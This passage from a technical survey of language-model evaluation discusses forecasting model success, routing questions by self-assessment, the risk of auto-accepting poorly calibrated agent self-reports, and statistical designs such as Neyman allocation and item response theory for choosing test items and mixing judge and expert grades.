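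Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured the share of questions an evaluator can keep without the error rate on them exceeding a chosen limit, much as Rodriguez and Rohrbach did for stated confidence. The share dropped sharply when the limit fell from 20% to 10% or lower. This measure accounts for accuracy because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless.

These were basic assessors of older models, so the method can probably do better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an assessor covering more than 100 tasks that predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. They also cite a test in which human forecasts of GPT-4's success were only slightly better than guessing, so people are not an obvious alternative to assessors.

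*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends the idea to coding agents. It adds features of the task and the agent to item response theory, and tests whether an agent's ability is the sum of one part for its language model and another for the software around it. If so, an evaluator could forecast how a model and a piece of software will perform together after seeing each only in other combinations. The forecasts have to beat simple baselines, such as the agent's average success rate when the task is new, or other agents' success rate on the same task when the agent is new.

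### Routing by self-assessment

A routing scheme uses such forecasts to decide which model should handle each question. A small model might answer the questions it expects to get right and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive model. Suppose the small model can solve 70 of 100 questions and the strong model gets 95% right, including 95% of those the small model sends it. The table compares routing at two levels of self-knowledge with sending the same number of questions at random.

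| Questions the small model keeps | Sent to the strong model | Correct with self-assessment | Correct with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of those it can solve, 72% of the others | 19 | 77 | 75 |
| 90% of those it can solve, 30% of the others | 28 | 90 | 77 |

Good self-assessment brings the total close to the strong model's 95 with 28% of its calls. With weak self-assessment, most of the improvement over the small model's 70 comes from using the strong model more often.

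Yang and colleagues report that training a model to assess itself improves routing between a local model and a cloud model, and that prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions. An evaluator could instead attach a separate probe to the unchanged model. On mathematics, such a probe had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 for two small models, while reinforcement learning reached about 0.85. An assessor that reads only the question needs even less computation because the small model does not have to run. Many routers use no forecasts and are trained to choose a model directly.

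The stakes are higher when a favorable self-report means that nobody checks the work. If a company accepts every patch that its agent says solves the task, then at the rates of 85% and 72% it will accept about 76 of 100 patches, 50 of them wrong. Kaddour and colleagues warn that automatic acceptance based on poorly calibrated reviews is dangerous.

Judges can also use routing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) mentions a scheme in which a cheap judge passes a case to an expensive one when its calibrated confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues point out that if the evaluator drops such cases instead, this may introduce a new error into the scores. A model with many hard-to-grade mistakes would look better because those mistakes wouldn't be counted.

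### Choosing which items to test

Forecasts can improve a test without replacing it. Suppose half the items in a large pool are easy, with an expected success rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a rate of 50%. A random sample of 200 gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Results on the easy items vary little, so the evaluator can test fewer of them. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

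√(0.95 × 0.05) : √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.22 : 0.50

The evaluator would test 61 easy items and 139 hard ones, and the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. The evaluator would have to weight each group's score by the group's share of the pool, because a plain average of the 200 results would be about 64% when the true score is 72.5%.

If the forecasts are wrong, this estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because the score comes from real results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the rule to language models. The forecaster can be smaller than the model under test. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to choose items for testing Llama 2 70B.

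When a judge has already graded every item, expert grades instead help most where the difference between expert and judge is hard to predict, even if the evaluated model does well there. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of arithmetic answers and 25% of essays, and is too lenient as often as too harsh. The differences between expert and judge grades then have standard deviations of 0.1 for arithmetic and 0.5 for essays, so if there are equal numbers of each, experts should grade five essays for every arithmetic answer. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this kind of selection with a prediction-powered correction and prove that the estimate remains unbiased.

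To place a model on a scale of general ability, an evaluator needs yet another selection of items. In item response theory, an item's information about ability is a² × p × (1 − p), where a is the item's steepness and p is the model's chance of success. An item with p = 0.5 is about five times as informative as an equally steep one with p = 0.95. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses this measure to choose items as testing proceeds. Its estimates depend on the fitted curves being right, whereas estimates from a weighted sample do not.

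The best mix of judge scores and expert grades also depends on their prices. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. At that price, the 10,000 judge scores and 200 expert grades in the earlier example would cost as much as 825 expert grades, which on their own would give a standard error of 1.7 points. The original mix would give a larger error, even if the judge disagreed with the experts only 8% of the time. With that judge, spending the same money on about 580 expert grades and 3,900 judge scores would reduce the error to 1.3 points. If an expert grade cost a thousand times as much as a judge score, the original 10,000 scores would be well worth buying, because they would cost only as much as 10 expert grades.

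Weak self-reports give little guidance on where to test. With the rates of 85% and 72%, the model claims success on 76% of tasks. Neyman allocation would assign 79% of the tests to those tasks, close to the 76% they would get under random sampling. Testing only the tasks on which the model did not claim success would be much worse, because it would find only about 20 of the 70 failures in 100 tasks.
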